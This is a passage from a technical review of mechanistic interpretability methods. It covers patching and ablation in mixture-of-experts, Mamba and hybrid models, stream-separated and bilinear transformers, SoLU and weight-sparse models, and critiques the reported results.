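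Xu and colleagues also built a predictor that uses the stored outputs of unchosen experts to estimate the effect of switching. On one set of questions, it cut the error by 60% in Qwen3.6 and 47% in Gemma 4. It needs more compute than running the patches, so real patches are better for now. Their experiments replaced whole experts, and a patch to a single attention head may cause fewer switches.

Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, found the same problem with integrated gradients, whose attributions should sum more closely to the full change in output as the number of steps increases. In OLMoE, a small open model, the median share left unexplained was 56% with 20 steps, 121% with 50 and 47% with 200. With the experts fixed to those chosen for the real input, the median fell steadily, from 37% with 50 steps to 17% with 200.

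It makes sense to run both versions, as with the mixing maps in DeepSeek-V4-Flash, because the difference between them shows how much of an effect comes from rerouting.

### Patching and removing experts

The same distinction applies to removing an expert. An experimenter can subtract the expert's term without replacing it, or block its score before routing so that the next-ranked expert takes its place.

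Lu, Modarressi and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models*, kept the routing fixed. They added noise to the subject of a factual prompt, then restored clean values at the last token. If $c_e$ is what expert $e$ contributes to the layer's output, or zero if the router did not choose it, the patch adds

$$\delta_e=c_e(\text{clean})-c_e(\text{noised}).$$

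In Qwen3-30B-A3B, restoring the whole expert layer 44 raised the logit difference by 0.901 on 128 held-out facts. Restoring expert 69 alone raised it by 0.463, 51.4% as much. Restoring other active experts in the layer raised it much less on average, and patching in expert 69's change from a different fact had almost no effect (−0.032). But the patch never made the right answer the model's top prediction. If the noised run chose another expert in place of expert 69, the patch leaves that expert's output in the sum, so the layer combines nine experts instead of the usual eight.

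In Mixtral, by contrast, restoring layer 19 raised the logit difference by 0.457, but its most promising single expert did worse than the other active expert. The pair of experts active in the clean run beat random pairs by 0.303, but random pairs are a weak control because most of their experts contribute nothing in the clean run. The same pair beat other pairs drawn from experts active in either run by 0.176. A successful patch to a whole expert layer therefore doesn't show that one expert is responsible.

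*From Observation to Intervention* (Engmann, Adriano and Giese, 2026) tested whether four statistics, including how often an expert runs and the size of its output, can identify the important experts without patching. Across five layers in each of three models, none reliably predicted which active expert's removal would raise the loss more. In the early and middle layers of OLMoE, removing the seven highest-weighted of the eight active experts at a token raised the loss by less than 0.083 on average. At the last layer, removing two raised it by 0.155 and removing seven by 0.431.

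This may not mean that early experts duplicate each other, because removing one expert moved the residual stream 41 times as far in the last layer as in the first, and no later layer can compensate for a removal in the last. To avoid missing components that act together, *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency* (2026) removes at once all the experts it identifies for a question, about 20 of 5,760 in GLM-4.5-Air.

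Salomone, Gandhi and Asaria (2026), in *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?*, tested whether groups of experts specialise in a subject or language. They blocked 16 of the 128 experts at a time in Command A+, a model with 218 billion parameters, so other experts took over. Blocking the Arabic group raised the loss by 1.80 on Arabic text, against a threshold of 0.64 from random groups, and by 0.43 on English text. The Arabic group was the only one of six to pass their strict test for affecting mainly its own area. Blocking the Spanish group also harmed performance on Arabic, and the results for mathematics and code depended on the measure.

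The small number of specialised groups may partly reflect how the researchers formed them. They appear to have blocked the same expert numbers in every layer, but expert 30 in one layer is a different network from expert 30 in another. *A Persistent State for Auditable Mixture-of-Experts Routing* (2026) warns against treating experts in different layers as the same because their numbers match. Choosing the experts separately in each layer might produce more specialised groups.

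### Expert layers built for analysis

If each expert handles only some tokens, its neurons may be easier to interpret than those of an ordinary MLP. In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) trained simple classifiers to detect 58 concepts from one or a few neurons in 12 models. The best single neuron detected a concept more reliably in expert models than in ordinary ones, and the advantage was larger in models that use a smaller share of their experts per token. The comparison may favour experts, because the classifiers saw only tokens that the router had sent to the expert being tested.

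Yang, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable*, designed a model, MoE-X, to strengthen this effect. If expert $j$ has neuron activations $z^{(j)}$ and an output matrix $W^{(j)}$, the layer's output is

$$y=\sum_j W^{(j)}\big(g_j z^{(j)}\big)=\big[W^{(1)},\dots,W^{(M)}\big]\begin{bmatrix}g_1z^{(1)}\\ \vdots\\ g_Mz^{(M)}\end{bmatrix}.$$

A mixture-of-experts layer is one very wide MLP in which most neurons are zero for any given token. MoE-X uses the ReLU activation function, which sets negative inputs to zero, and sends each token to the experts with the fewest estimated active neurons. It computes this estimate from the experts' weights without running them.

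Yang and colleagues based the design of MoE-X on small models trained on chess games, where the board position provides known properties to look for. They scored how well the best neuron for each property detected it. An ordinary MLP four times the usual width scored 0.53, while a sparse autoencoder trained on the standard model scored 0.45 with a similar total number of parameters. They report that MoE-X has better perplexity than GPT-2 and more interpretable neurons than sparse autoencoders. Its router still picks a fixed number of experts, so an upstream patch can make the output jump.

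A more extreme design reduces each expert to a single neuron, which reads one direction of the residual stream and writes another. In *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts*, Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026) trained models of this kind with 76 to 84 million parameters and 1,024 experts per layer, four of which run at a time. They projected each expert's output direction onto the vocabulary to guess its role. Blocking one expert associated with time lowered the probability of time words by 33.7% on relevant prompts, and blocking one associated with places lowered the probability of place words by 23.2%.

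Blocking random experts had no effect, but a random expert is rarely among the four that run, so a random active expert would be a better control. The researchers judged that only 15% of the experts had one clear meaning and that 65% responded to a mixture. An expert that writes in a single direction is easy to patch, but that direction may have more than one meaning. The router in this model compares each token with the experts by angle, which makes the experts' roles easier to inspect. The model's perplexity was 33.9, compared with 32.8 for a version with an ordinary router.

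### Carrying a state instead of attending

Recurrent layers replace attention with a state of fixed size that the model updates at each token. The best-known kind is the state-space layer of Mamba, a family of language models from 2023. For each internal channel, the layer computes

$$h_t=A_t\odot h_{t-1}+B_t\,x_t,\qquad y_t=C_t\,h_t+D\,x_t .$$

Here $x_t$ is the channel's input, $h_t$ is the state, and $A_t$ sets how much of the old state is kept. The layer computes $A_t$, $B_t$ and $C_t$ from the current token, so what it keeps depends on that token. Linear attention also carries a state, the matrix $S_t=S_{t-1}+v_t k_t^\top$, which summarises all the keys and values so far. Without the softmax, the attention output is $\sum_p (q_t\cdot k_p)\,v_p = S_t q_t$.

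Neither layer stores an attention pattern, so an experimenter has no entry to swap for how much token 9 reads from token 4. Suppose half of the state survives each step, and tokens 1, 2 and 3 write 4, 2 and 0. The state after token 3 is $4\cdot\tfrac14+2\cdot\tfrac12=2$, and tokens 1 and 2 each contribute 1. Swapping that state replaces both contributions at once. Changing what token 1 writes isolates its contribution but also alters the state that token 2 reads.

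### What carried over to Mamba

A Mamba layer has no attention heads and no separate MLP. It passes the residual stream through a short convolution, which mixes each token with the few before it, and then through the state-space step. A second path multiplies the result by a gate. The layer adds its output back to the residual stream, so patching the stream or the connections between layers works as it does in a transformer.

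*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (Sharma, Atkinson and Bau, 2024) repeated causal tracing on Mamba-2.8b and compared it with Pythia-2.8b, a transformer of similar size. The study used 400 facts and corrupted prompts by swapping subjects instead of adding noise. As in transformers, patches to the residual stream had large effects at the subject's last token in the early and middle layers and at the prompt's last token in late layers. The output of the state-space step mattered only at the late site, as attention does in GPT models. But no part of the Mamba layer behaved like transformer MLPs, which matter only at the early site. Editing facts by changing weights also worked, most reliably in the matrix that produces the layer's output.

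Blocking attention between two chosen tokens did not carry over to recurrent layers, because the convolution and the nonlinear function after it mix neighbouring tokens before they reach the state. This makes it hard to remove one token's contribution from one later token. Sharma and colleagues instead replaced a token's input to the state with an average value, which cuts it off from all later tokens. Cutting off the subject in layers 43 to 48 sharply lowered the probability of the right answer. The result resembles the flow of information in transformers, but this method cannot identify which later token the information had to reach.

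*Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (Ensign and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studied a harder version of the names task in a 48-layer Mamba model with 370 million parameters. One prompt introduces three friends, Isaac, Lucas and Lauren, and stops just before naming who received a necklace from Lauren and Isaac. The correct answer is "Lucas". Patching each layer's input at each position suggested that layers 0 and 39 were important.

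They then tested where information has to move between tokens. They gave every layer's convolution values from a corrupted prompt, which also corrupts the state, and then restored layers one at a time until the model was right about 90% of the time. Layers 15 and 39 were in every resulting set of restored layers. Layer 0 was missing from 82% of the sets, so it matters for this task mostly through what it does within each token.

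Layer 39 could also mislead a sweep over positions, because its convolution shifts each name forward so that it enters the state one token later. An experimenter who patched the state-space input only at the name could conclude that the layer doesn't use the name. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso found the shift by patching the convolution's contributions from each preceding token separately. They don't know why the model does this. Their circuit consists of layers and connections at particular tokens, so it is coarser than the original circuit of attention heads in GPT-2 small.

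### Hybrid models

Many newer models, including Nemotron-H, Granite-H and RecurrentGemma, mix a few attention layers with many recurrent ones. Others, such as Falcon-H1, combine both kinds within a layer. *The Key Handoff* (Kale, Baser and Vishwanath, 2026) traced a two-step question through 12 hybrids and transformers. In one story, the ball belongs to Alice and Alice is in the office, and the model is asked where the ball is. In a second story, Alice is in the garden, and the line that put Alice in the office in the first story puts someone else in the kitchen.

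Kale and colleagues copied the residual stream at the final token from the first story into a run on the second. If the model then favours "office", the stream already held the answer. If it favours "garden", the stream held Alice's name, and if it favours "kitchen", the stream held a position in the text. In Nemotron-H, the stream carried mainly the name up to the last attention layer and the answer afterwards. Only four of the model's 52 layers are attention layers, but they accounted for 95% of the rise in the answer's score. Swapping the outputs of selected recurrent layers between runs about Alice and Bob changed whose location the model looked up, so these layers carry the name to the attention layer.

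Patching the residual stream at the final token leaves the recurrent states from earlier tokens in place, and later layers can still read them. Kale and colleagues tested this by writing a different fact into the states of the recurrent layers after the last attention layer. In four of the seven hybrids they tested, this raised the odds of the new answer by a factor of 1.3 to 2.7. A complete sweep of a hybrid therefore has to patch the states as well as the stream.

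Other work finds that recurrent states alone are poor at exact recall. Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*, let Qwen3.5 and Falcon-H1 read a text, then kept either the attention keys and values or the recurrent state. The models retained 64% to 98% of their accuracy at retrieving facts with only the keys and values, and none with only the recurrent state. The recurrent state preserved the language of the output 70% to 80% of the time, compared with 1% for the keys and values. *Balancing Memory Pathways* (2026) also finds that removing attention from Qwen3.5 hurts retrieval more than removing recurrence does, while removing recurrence hurts general text prediction more.

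Deleting one kind of memory puts the model in a state that never occurs in normal use, so some of the loss could come from the disruption itself. Afendulev and colleagues also ran a test without deletion, pairing the keys and values from one text with the recurrent state from another. The model took the fact from the first text and the language from the second. This is compatible with the findings of Kale and colleagues, who measured a modest shift in the odds and did not test whether the recurrent state could supply the answer by itself.

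## Models built with separated streams or simpler nonlinearities

Most fixes for the problems above change the experiment, not the model, for example by freezing a scale or reading the logits before the cap. A few researchers instead train models whose parts are easier to patch separately.

The most literal way to separate parts is to stop adding layer outputs together. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) uses a toy transformer with two attention layers of one head each. It places each layer's output beside the existing stream instead of adding it. With $A_1$ and $A_2$ for the attention patterns, the states are

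$$H_1=[\,X \mid A_1X\,],\qquad H_2=[\,H_1 \mid A_2H_1\,].$$

Every output keeps its own coordinates, so an experimenter can swap one output without changing the rest of the state. But the stream doubles in width at each layer, so 12 layers would make it 4,096 times as wide. Larger models have to keep summing outputs into one stream and restrict which part of it each component can write to.

### One stream for attention, one for MLPs

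Kerce and Fox (2026), in *The Dual-Stream Transformer*, split the state at each token into two full-size vectors, $x=x_t+x_e$. The token stream $x_t$ starts as the token's embedding, and only attention writes to it. The context stream $x_e$ starts at zero, and only MLPs write to it. Leaving out normalisation,

$$x_t^{l+1}=x_t^l+\mathrm{Attn}\big(x^l,\,x_t^l\big),\qquad x_e^{l+1}=x_e^l+\mathrm{MLP}\big(x_t^{l+1}+x_e^l\big).$$

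Hyper-connections also use several streams, but they do so to improve performance, and they mix the streams at every layer. Here, no mixer moves content between the two streams.

Heads compute their queries and keys from the sum of the streams, but take their values from the token stream alone. An MLP can therefore change where later heads attend, but no head can copy its output. If patching an MLP changes a later head's output, at least one attention pattern must have changed, whereas in GPT-2 the head might have copied the MLP's output.

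A stricter version freezes the token stream at the embeddings and sends all outputs to the context stream. Each head then writes a weighted sum of vectors that depend only on the tokens. One head can influence another only through the second head's queries and keys, so path patching between heads doesn't need to test value inputs.

### Four degrees of separation between heads

Kerce and Fox also divide the stream into slices, one per head. With 512 entries and 8 heads, each slice has 64 entries. In an ordinary transformer, the value and output matrices can mix all the entries. The table shows four ways to restrict these matrices.

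| Mixing | What head $k$ gets | Weights in one matrix |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Slice $k$, unchanged | 0 |
| Independent | Slice $k$, through a matrix of its own | 32,768 |
| Kronecker | A weighted sum of whole slices, with one number per slice | 64 |
| Dense | Any combination of all entries | 262,144 |

Kronecker mixing computes $y_k=\sum_h W_{kh}\,x_h$, where $W_{kh}$ is the strength of the route from head $h$ to head $k$. An experimenter can read this strength directly, or set the entry to zero to cut the route. In the trained models, the weights were close to 1 in the first layers and reached about 3.5 in the last. Contrary to Kerce and Fox's description, the four options do not form a ladder on which each can do everything the previous one can. The two middle options restrict different things, and the 64 numbers in Kronecker mixing cannot reproduce an arbitrary set of 32,768.

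Normalisation also works slice by slice:

$$\mathrm{CLN}(x)_h=\gamma_h\odot\frac{x_h-\mu_h}{\sigma_h}+\beta_h ,$$

where $\mu_h$ and $\sigma_h$ come from the entries of slice $h$ only. If two components write to different slices, removing one no longer rescales the other, as it did in the four-entry example.

The isolation has three gaps. Dense matrices still compute queries and keys from the whole stream, so any slice can affect where any head attends. Kerce and Fox's recommended configuration uses ordinary dense MLPs, which read and write every slice. The last normalisation before the unembedding is an ordinary LayerNorm, so patching one slice still rescales every contribution to the logits.

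### What the separation costs

Kerce and Fox trained six-layer models with 23 to 29 million parameters on grade-school teaching materials. The table shows how the mixing options affected validation loss.

| Attention matrices | MLP matrices | Loss | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | Dense | 2.42 | – |
| Kronecker | Dense | 2.48 | 2.5% |
| Independent | Dense | 2.50 | 3.3% |
| Independent | Independent | 2.62 | 7.9% |

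The paper calls the model in the top row a standard transformer, but it already has two streams, so the increases in loss don't include the effect of splitting the stream. In a separate comparison, with a larger vocabulary and less training, the loss was 2.58 with one stream, 2.67 with two, and 2.66 with a frozen token stream. If the increase from splitting adds to the one in the table, the recommended Kronecker version's loss is about 6% higher than an ordinary transformer's. Part of the gap may come from size, because the restricted matrices have far fewer weights.

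Differences this small are also hard to interpret without stable baselines. In a test of different numbers of heads, the Kronecker model with six heads has a loss of 2.84. The model that scored 2.48 has the same vocabulary size and nearly the same width, and was trained for the same number of epochs. The gap between them is six times the 0.06 increase in loss attributed to Kronecker mixing.

### Removing a stream

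To check that the streams do different jobs, Kerce and Fox zeroed each one in a trained model. Zeroing the token stream raised the loss by 36%, from 2.85 to 3.89, while zeroing the context stream raised it by 9.5%, to 3.12. This fits their description of the token stream as essential and the context stream as a refinement. But the token stream holds the embeddings and everything attention has written, so zeroing it removes much more than zeroing the context stream does. They also don't say whether they zeroed the streams at every layer or only at the end. A model without access to its input at any layer would probably do worse than 3.89, which suggests they zeroed the streams late.

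Another experiment replaced the token stream with random vocabulary embeddings. The paper's text reports that this did more damage than zeroing the stream and concludes that the model relies on specific learned structure. However, the paper's table shows an increase of 28% for random embeddings and 36% for zeroing, so the experiment does not support that conclusion.

Another experiment multiplied the attention scores by up to 16 before the softmax, which makes each head attend almost entirely to one token. The loss rose by 16% with Kronecker mixing, 20% with dense mixing and 27% with independent mixing. Kerce and Fox take this as evidence that the models learned discrete algorithms. The dense model's loss rose only 4 percentage points more than the Kronecker model's, so the restrictions on mixing do not explain the robustness.

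### Do interventions become cleaner?

The paper reports no activation patching and no measurement of self-repair. Two follow-ups from the same group ablate individual heads.

*Interpretable-by-Design Transformers via Architectural Stream Independence* (Kerce and Fox, 2026) compared four models of 13 to 22 million parameters trained on children's stories. One was an ordinary transformer and the other three had frozen token streams. Freezing the stream alone raised the loss by 1.6%. Adding independent attention brought the increase to 5.2%. Adding independent MLPs brought it to 16%, and that model had 40% fewer parameters than the ordinary one.

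They then silenced the heads whose attention depended most on word order. In sentences such as "Tim saw a key and a box. He used it", they measured how much more strongly "it" attended to the tool than to the container. If word order and meaning are separate, silencing these heads should leave that preference intact. The standardised drop in the preference was 0.158 in the model with independent attention and dense MLPs, and 0.298 in the ordinary transformer. The abstract compares 0.158 with 0.672 for "baselines", but 0.672 is the drop in the most restricted of the frozen-stream models.

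By raw score, the model that supposedly suffered minimal damage lost 86% of its preference for the tool, which fell from 0.0058 to 0.0008. The model that supposedly collapsed lost 66%, falling from 0.0201 to 0.0068. The standardised figure is small for the first model because its preference was tiny to begin with. The score also measures attention, not the model's output.

The follow-up also weakens a claim about specialised heads. In the first paper, one head of a model with independent attention attended to the word a pronoun refers to in 48.3% of cases, compared with around 25% to 30% for heads in the dense version. In the follow-up, an ordinary transformer's best head reached 46.9%. The separated model's specialised heads are easier to find because they are concentrated in layers 3 and 4, but they attend to the correct word only slightly more often.

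In *Engineering Verifiable Modularity in Transformers via Per-Layer Supervision*, Kerce (2026) tried to reduce self-repair. He trained two six-layer models with frozen token streams and gated attention. One had an ordinary training loss, and the other was also trained to predict the next token from the stream at every layer, which he expected to discourage layers from duplicating one another. The table gives the change in the right answer's probability when he zeroed a pair of heads.

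| Task | Test cases | With per-layer loss | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping a word's capital letter | 8 | −11.4% | −2.1% |
| Matching a pronoun's gender | 16 | −2.0% | −0.3% |
| Pronouns that need world knowledge | 50 | +1.15% | +0.05% |

Kerce concludes that per-layer supervision makes ablation effects 5 to 23 times larger and that self-repair masks the damage in the ordinary model. The evidence for self-repair is weak. All the ablated heads are in the last layer, where only one MLP and the final normalisation can compensate. The heads in the ordinary model may instead contribute less. Kerce did not measure the heads' direct effects, which would have settled this.

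The ratios are unreliable too. The factor of 23 is the ratio of two averages whose confidence intervals both include zero, and a chart in the same paper gives −2.7% and −0.7% for capital letters. Zeroing the heads chosen for capital letters also changed pronoun gender more in the ordinary model (−3.3%) than in the supervised one (−0.2%). The supervised model's answers do depend more on these heads, but the better evidence is the spread of effects on the 50 pronoun cases, which has a standard deviation of 6.32% in the supervised model and 0.63% in the ordinary one. Both models have separated streams, so separation alone was not enough to make the heads matter.

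Only *Stream separation improves Bregman conditioning in transformers* (Kerce, 2026) tests stream separation and per-layer supervision both separately and together, at equal parameter counts. It measures the number of directions in which a small change to an intermediate state noticeably changes the next-token prediction decoded from that state. For the ordinary models, that number was about 8 out of 516. Separating the streams raised it by up to 22, and per-layer supervision helped less. This matters for steering, where an experimenter adds a chosen vector to the stream, but it does not show that patching one component has a cleaner effect.

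### Bilinear MLPs

Another approach keeps the single stream and simplifies the function inside the MLP. Many recent models have gated MLPs, which compute $(Wx)\odot\sigma(Vx)$ with some curved function $\sigma$. A bilinear MLP leaves out $\sigma$:

$$g(x)=(Wx)\odot(Vx).$$

Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, use the fact that the layer's output along any direction $u$ is then a quadratic function of its input:

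$$u\cdot\mathrm{MLP}(x)=x^\top Q\,x=\sum_i\lambda_i\,(v_i^\top x)^2 .$$

The symmetric matrix $Q$ depends only on the weights and on $u$, and $\lambda_i$ and $v_i$ are its eigenvalues and eigenvectors. An experimenter can compute all three without running the model on any text.

The algebra also makes patches to the MLP's input exactly predictable. If a patch changes the input by $\delta$, the output along $u$ changes by

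$$2\,x^\top Q\,\delta+\delta^\top Q\,\delta .$$

The first term is the attribution patching estimate and the second is the curvature correction that Zhang and Wang add. Together they give the exact change, because a quadratic function has no third derivative. Suppose the output is $x_1x_2$ and a patch moves the input from $(3,2)$ to $(1,1)$. The true change is −5. The gradient gives −7 and the correction adds 2. The two terms are exact for one MLP with its normalisation scale fixed. Attention and later layers add further nonlinearity, and two bilinear MLPs in a row give a polynomial of degree four.

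Bilinear MLPs perform nearly as well as the usual gated MLPs. Pearce and colleagues report that the two reach the same loss for equal training time, and that bilinear MLPs have slightly higher loss for equal data. On handwritten digits, keeping only a handful of eigenvectors per digit lowered accuracy by about 0.01%. They also solved a puzzle in which a classifier labels images by their similarity to a secret target or to its negative. They found the target in a single eigenvector derived from the weights of their bilinear version.

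In a language model, they used sparse autoencoders to define one MLP's input and output features, then studied how the MLP builds the output features from the input features. They found a small circuit that reverses the sentiment of the next word after "not". The eigenvectors are not always easy to interpret, but *Weight-based Decomposition* (2024), an earlier paper on the method, reports that weight decay and noisy training inputs made them clearer.

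### Backpack models

Bilinear MLPs make one layer exact. In a Backpack model, the whole last step from words to logits is exact. *Backpack Language Models* (2023) gives every token in the vocabulary several fixed sense vectors $C(x_j)_\ell$, which do not depend on context. The state that predicts the next token is a weighted sum of the sense vectors of all tokens so far:

$$o_i=\sum_j\sum_\ell\alpha_{\ell ij}\,C(x_j)_\ell,\qquad \text{logits}=E^\top o_i .$$

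An ordinary transformer computes the nonnegative weights $\alpha$ from the text. Each sense of each earlier word adds exactly $\alpha_{\ell ij}\,(e_{\text{right}}-e_{\text{wrong}})\cdot C(x_j)_\ell$ to the logit difference, where the $e$ vectors are the two answers' columns of $E$. There is no final normalisation scale to freeze. Editing a sense vector changes the word's contribution wherever the word occurs, in proportion to $\alpha$.

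The design also means that a patch inside the transformer can affect the output only by changing $\alpha$, so its effect on a prediction splits exactly into contributions from the change in one weight per sense and token. Explaining why the transformer produced those weights is as hard as in any other model. Heads in the frozen token stream also write weighted sums of fixed vectors, but the MLPs there add a second source of content.

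The published model needs 37% more parameters than an ordinary transformer to reach the same loss. It has 170 million parameters, 124 million of them in the transformer that computes $\alpha$, and its loss matches that of an ordinary 124-million-parameter transformer. *Character-level Chinese Backpack Language Models* (2023) later applied the design to Chinese characters.

Other designs use units that people can name. *Legible-by-Construction* (2026) builds attention and MLP layers from logical operations on sets and reports that the resulting language model matches a conventional baseline in quality. The company Guide Labs trained a larger model, with 8 billion parameters, whose predictions must pass through a module of human-understandable concepts. Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo (2025) report in *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* that this did not reduce performance.

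### Softmax linear units

The largest model in this group has about 50 billion parameters and uses a different activation function. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, wanted neurons that each respond to one recognisable thing, and replaced the usual GeLU function with

$$\mathrm{SoLU}(x)=x\odot\mathrm{softmax}(x).$$

Large entries suppress small ones, so $(4,1,4,1)$ becomes roughly $(2,0,2,0)$. A feature spread evenly over four neurons, $(1,1,1,1)$, shrinks to a quarter of its size. The function therefore encourages the model to give a feature its own neuron.

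On its own, the change made models perform like ordinary ones 30% to 50% smaller. With an extra LayerNorm right after the SoLU, models from 10 million to 50 billion parameters performed like ordinary models between 0.95 and 1.05 times their size.

Three of the researchers spent one or two minutes per neuron looking at text that strongly activated it, without knowing which model the neuron came from. They judged 60% of neurons interpretable in SoLU models with up to 40 layers, compared with 35% in ordinary models. In the 64-layer models, the figures were 42% and 33%. A model with the extra LayerNorm but no SoLU scored about halfway between the ordinary and SoLU models, so SoLU accounts for only part of the improvement.

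SoLU neurons are easier to label but not easier to patch, because each neuron's activation depends on the other neurons' inputs. In a layer of four, for example, a neuron with input 4 has an activation of 1.96 if one other neuron also has input 4 and the rest have 0, but 3.41 if that other neuron has input 2. This dependence hardly matters in a normal run, because the softmax's denominator is the same for the whole layer and the LayerNorm divides it out. But if an experimenter copies one neuron's activation from another run, the layer contains values with two different denominators, which no longer cancel. Copying the neuron's input instead, before the SoLU, avoids this mismatch. The LayerNorm still rescales all the other neurons after either patch.

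### What a restricted model can hide

The extra LayerNorm also undermines SoLU's purpose. SoLU shrinks features that are spread over many neurons, but the LayerNorm then divides the layer by a small number, which enlarges them again. The model can therefore keep using these features in activations so small that a researcher would overlook them. Elhage and colleagues call this smuggling. One of them sorted about a thousand pieces of text for a neuron that responds to "left" and "right". Weak activations were unrelated to those words much more often after the LayerNorm than before it. The test was informal and not blinded, but he thought the effect was too large to be an accident.

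The researchers still consider SoLU a net gain because it let them understand many neurons they had made no progress on, especially in the first MLP layer. They also note that performance recovered once the model could spread features over neurons again, which suggests that ordinary models need to do so. In both replies, they concede that part of the computation is now hidden. Since publication, they have also become more pessimistic about their measure of interpretability, because it covers only a neuron's strongest activations and the hidden features are in the weak ones.

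In the dual-stream models, freezing the token stream also does not rule out a second copy of its information, because MLPs read that stream and can write the same information into the context stream. Oskin (2026), in *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers*, found that a legibility penalty meant to turn units into decisive detectors could make them collapse instead.

Patching can measure how much of a layer's effect lies outside its interpretable units. The experimenter swaps only those units between two runs, then swaps the whole layer's output at the same place, and compares the effects. In a SoLU model, the interpretable units would be the neurons with large activations. If swapping them reproduces most of the whole-layer effect, the small activations carry little of what distinguishes the two prompts. None of the papers on these designs reports this comparison.

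## Models trained with sparse weights

Stream separation limits where a component writes and bilinear MLPs limit what function it computes, but both leave most layers densely connected. Every MLP neuron in GPT-2 small reads from and writes to all 768 entries of the residual stream, and ordinary training does not push weights to exactly zero.

Many researchers also think that models represent more concepts than they have neurons by giving each concept a direction that overlaps slightly with others. This is called superposition, and it works because only a few concepts matter at any one token. It makes patching harder because swapping one neuron changes a small part of many concepts, and the concept under study can survive because other neurons carry the rest of it.

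Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, removed most of the connections during training. A neuron needs one weight to read a concept stored in a single entry of the residual stream, but 50 weights to read one spread over 50 entries, so a model with few weights does better to keep each concept in one entry. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), a summary for general readers, contrasts neurons in a dense model, which have thousands of connections, with neurons in a sparse model, which have a few dozen.

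### Training with most weights at zero

After every training step, the software sets all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. The model starts dense, and the share of nonzero weights falls to its target over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. The software also keeps only the largest quarter of the activations at each site.

The models otherwise resemble GPT-2. Most have eight layers and 2,048 entries in the residual stream, and they were trained on Python code written by larger OpenAI models. Gao and colleagues used RMSNorm because LayerNorm subtracts the mean, which would make zero entries nonzero. RMSNorm still divides by the overall size of the stream, so a patch to one component rescales what every later layer reads.

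### Pruning a model down to one task

To study a behaviour, Gao and colleagues look for the smallest part of the model that can still perform it, which they call a circuit. They wrote 20 tasks in which the model chooses between two continuations of some code, such as a single or a double closing quote. A circuit consists of nodes and edges. A node is one neuron, one entry of a head's query, key or value, or one stream entry as a layer reads or writes it. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes.

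Each node $i$ gets a learned number $\tau_i$ that decides whether it stays in the circuit:

$$x_i \;\to\; m_i\,x_i+(1-m_i)\,\mu_i,\qquad m_i=\begin{cases}1 & \tau_i>0\\ 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $\mu_i$ is the node's average activation over the training text. The search works as follows:

1. Run the task's prompts with the current masks, using the same mask at every token.
2. Compute the task loss plus a penalty proportional to the number of nodes kept, $\sum_i m_i$.
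3. Adjust the $\tau_i$ by gradient descent. The step from 0 to 1 has no useful slope, so the backward pass substitutes the slope of a smooth curve.
4. At the end, find the number of nodes at which the loss equals a target, usually 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% on the right answer. A final fit rescales and shifts the logits.

The model's weights do not change during this search. Learned masks found much smaller circuits than ranking nodes by a gradient estimate did.

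Gao and colleagues replaced activations with their average values instead of patching between matched prompts, because patching misses whatever the two prompts share. In one task, a variable starts as either a set or a string, and the model later has to continue with ".add" or "+=". The variable's name is the same in both prompts, so patching shows no effect from the nodes that carry the name, although the model needs them to look up the right variable. In early experiments, patching gave better scores but less satisfying circuits.

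### Smaller circuits

Circuits in sparse models had about 16 times fewer edges than circuits in dense models with the same loss on ordinary code. To test whether a circuit was necessary, Gao and colleagues set only its nodes to their averages, which severely damaged performance on the task.

Ordinary dense models may also have compact circuits that the right search method can find. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues find that the MLP neurons of these models form as sparse a basis as the features of sparse autoencoders. They also find that about 100 neurons control whether a verb agrees with its subject.

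The circuit for closing a string is small enough to describe in full, with 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron in the first MLP layer is positive for both kinds of quote, so it detects that a quote is present. Another neuron in that layer is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one, so its sign gives the type. An attention head in layer 10 uses the first neuron as its key and the second as its value. Its query at the last token is nearly constant, so the head attends to the opening quote, copies the type, and raises the logit of the matching closing quote.

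Patching between a single-quote and a double-quote prompt should find the value but miss the key, because the detector is positive in both.

The two neurons and the head's key and value channels have 41 edges to the rest of the model, and the circuit uses nine of them. Gao and colleagues therefore hope that a researcher could trace such a circuit without task data. The other two circuits they worked through by hand were harder. Each of the three took a researcher about a day, including activation patching to check the descriptions, and the team chose all three because they looked simple.

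One of the harder circuits determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two. A head attends almost equally to all earlier tokens and averages a signal that is active at each opening bracket. A later head compares that average with a threshold. This explanation predicts that the model will fail on long nested lists, because two open brackets average 0.1 over 20 tokens but only 0.02 over 100. The full, unpruned model failed on such lists, and so did dense models of similar ability. Adding an unmatched bracket in a comment caused the opposite error, closing a flat list with two brackets.

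The drawing of this circuit is less complete than the string circuit's. Gao and colleagues removed some components that looked redundant and enlarged two others to compensate, a step they warn can hide superposition. The circuit's six channels have 283 edges to the rest of the model.

### What sparsity costs

At a fixed model size, setting more weights to zero made the circuits smaller and the model worse at predicting code. Widening the model while keeping the number of nonzero weights constant made the circuits smaller and the predictions better, since a wider model has more possible places for the same number of nonzero weights. But Gao and colleagues have not managed to keep the circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. GPT-2 small has 124 million weights, nearly all nonzero.

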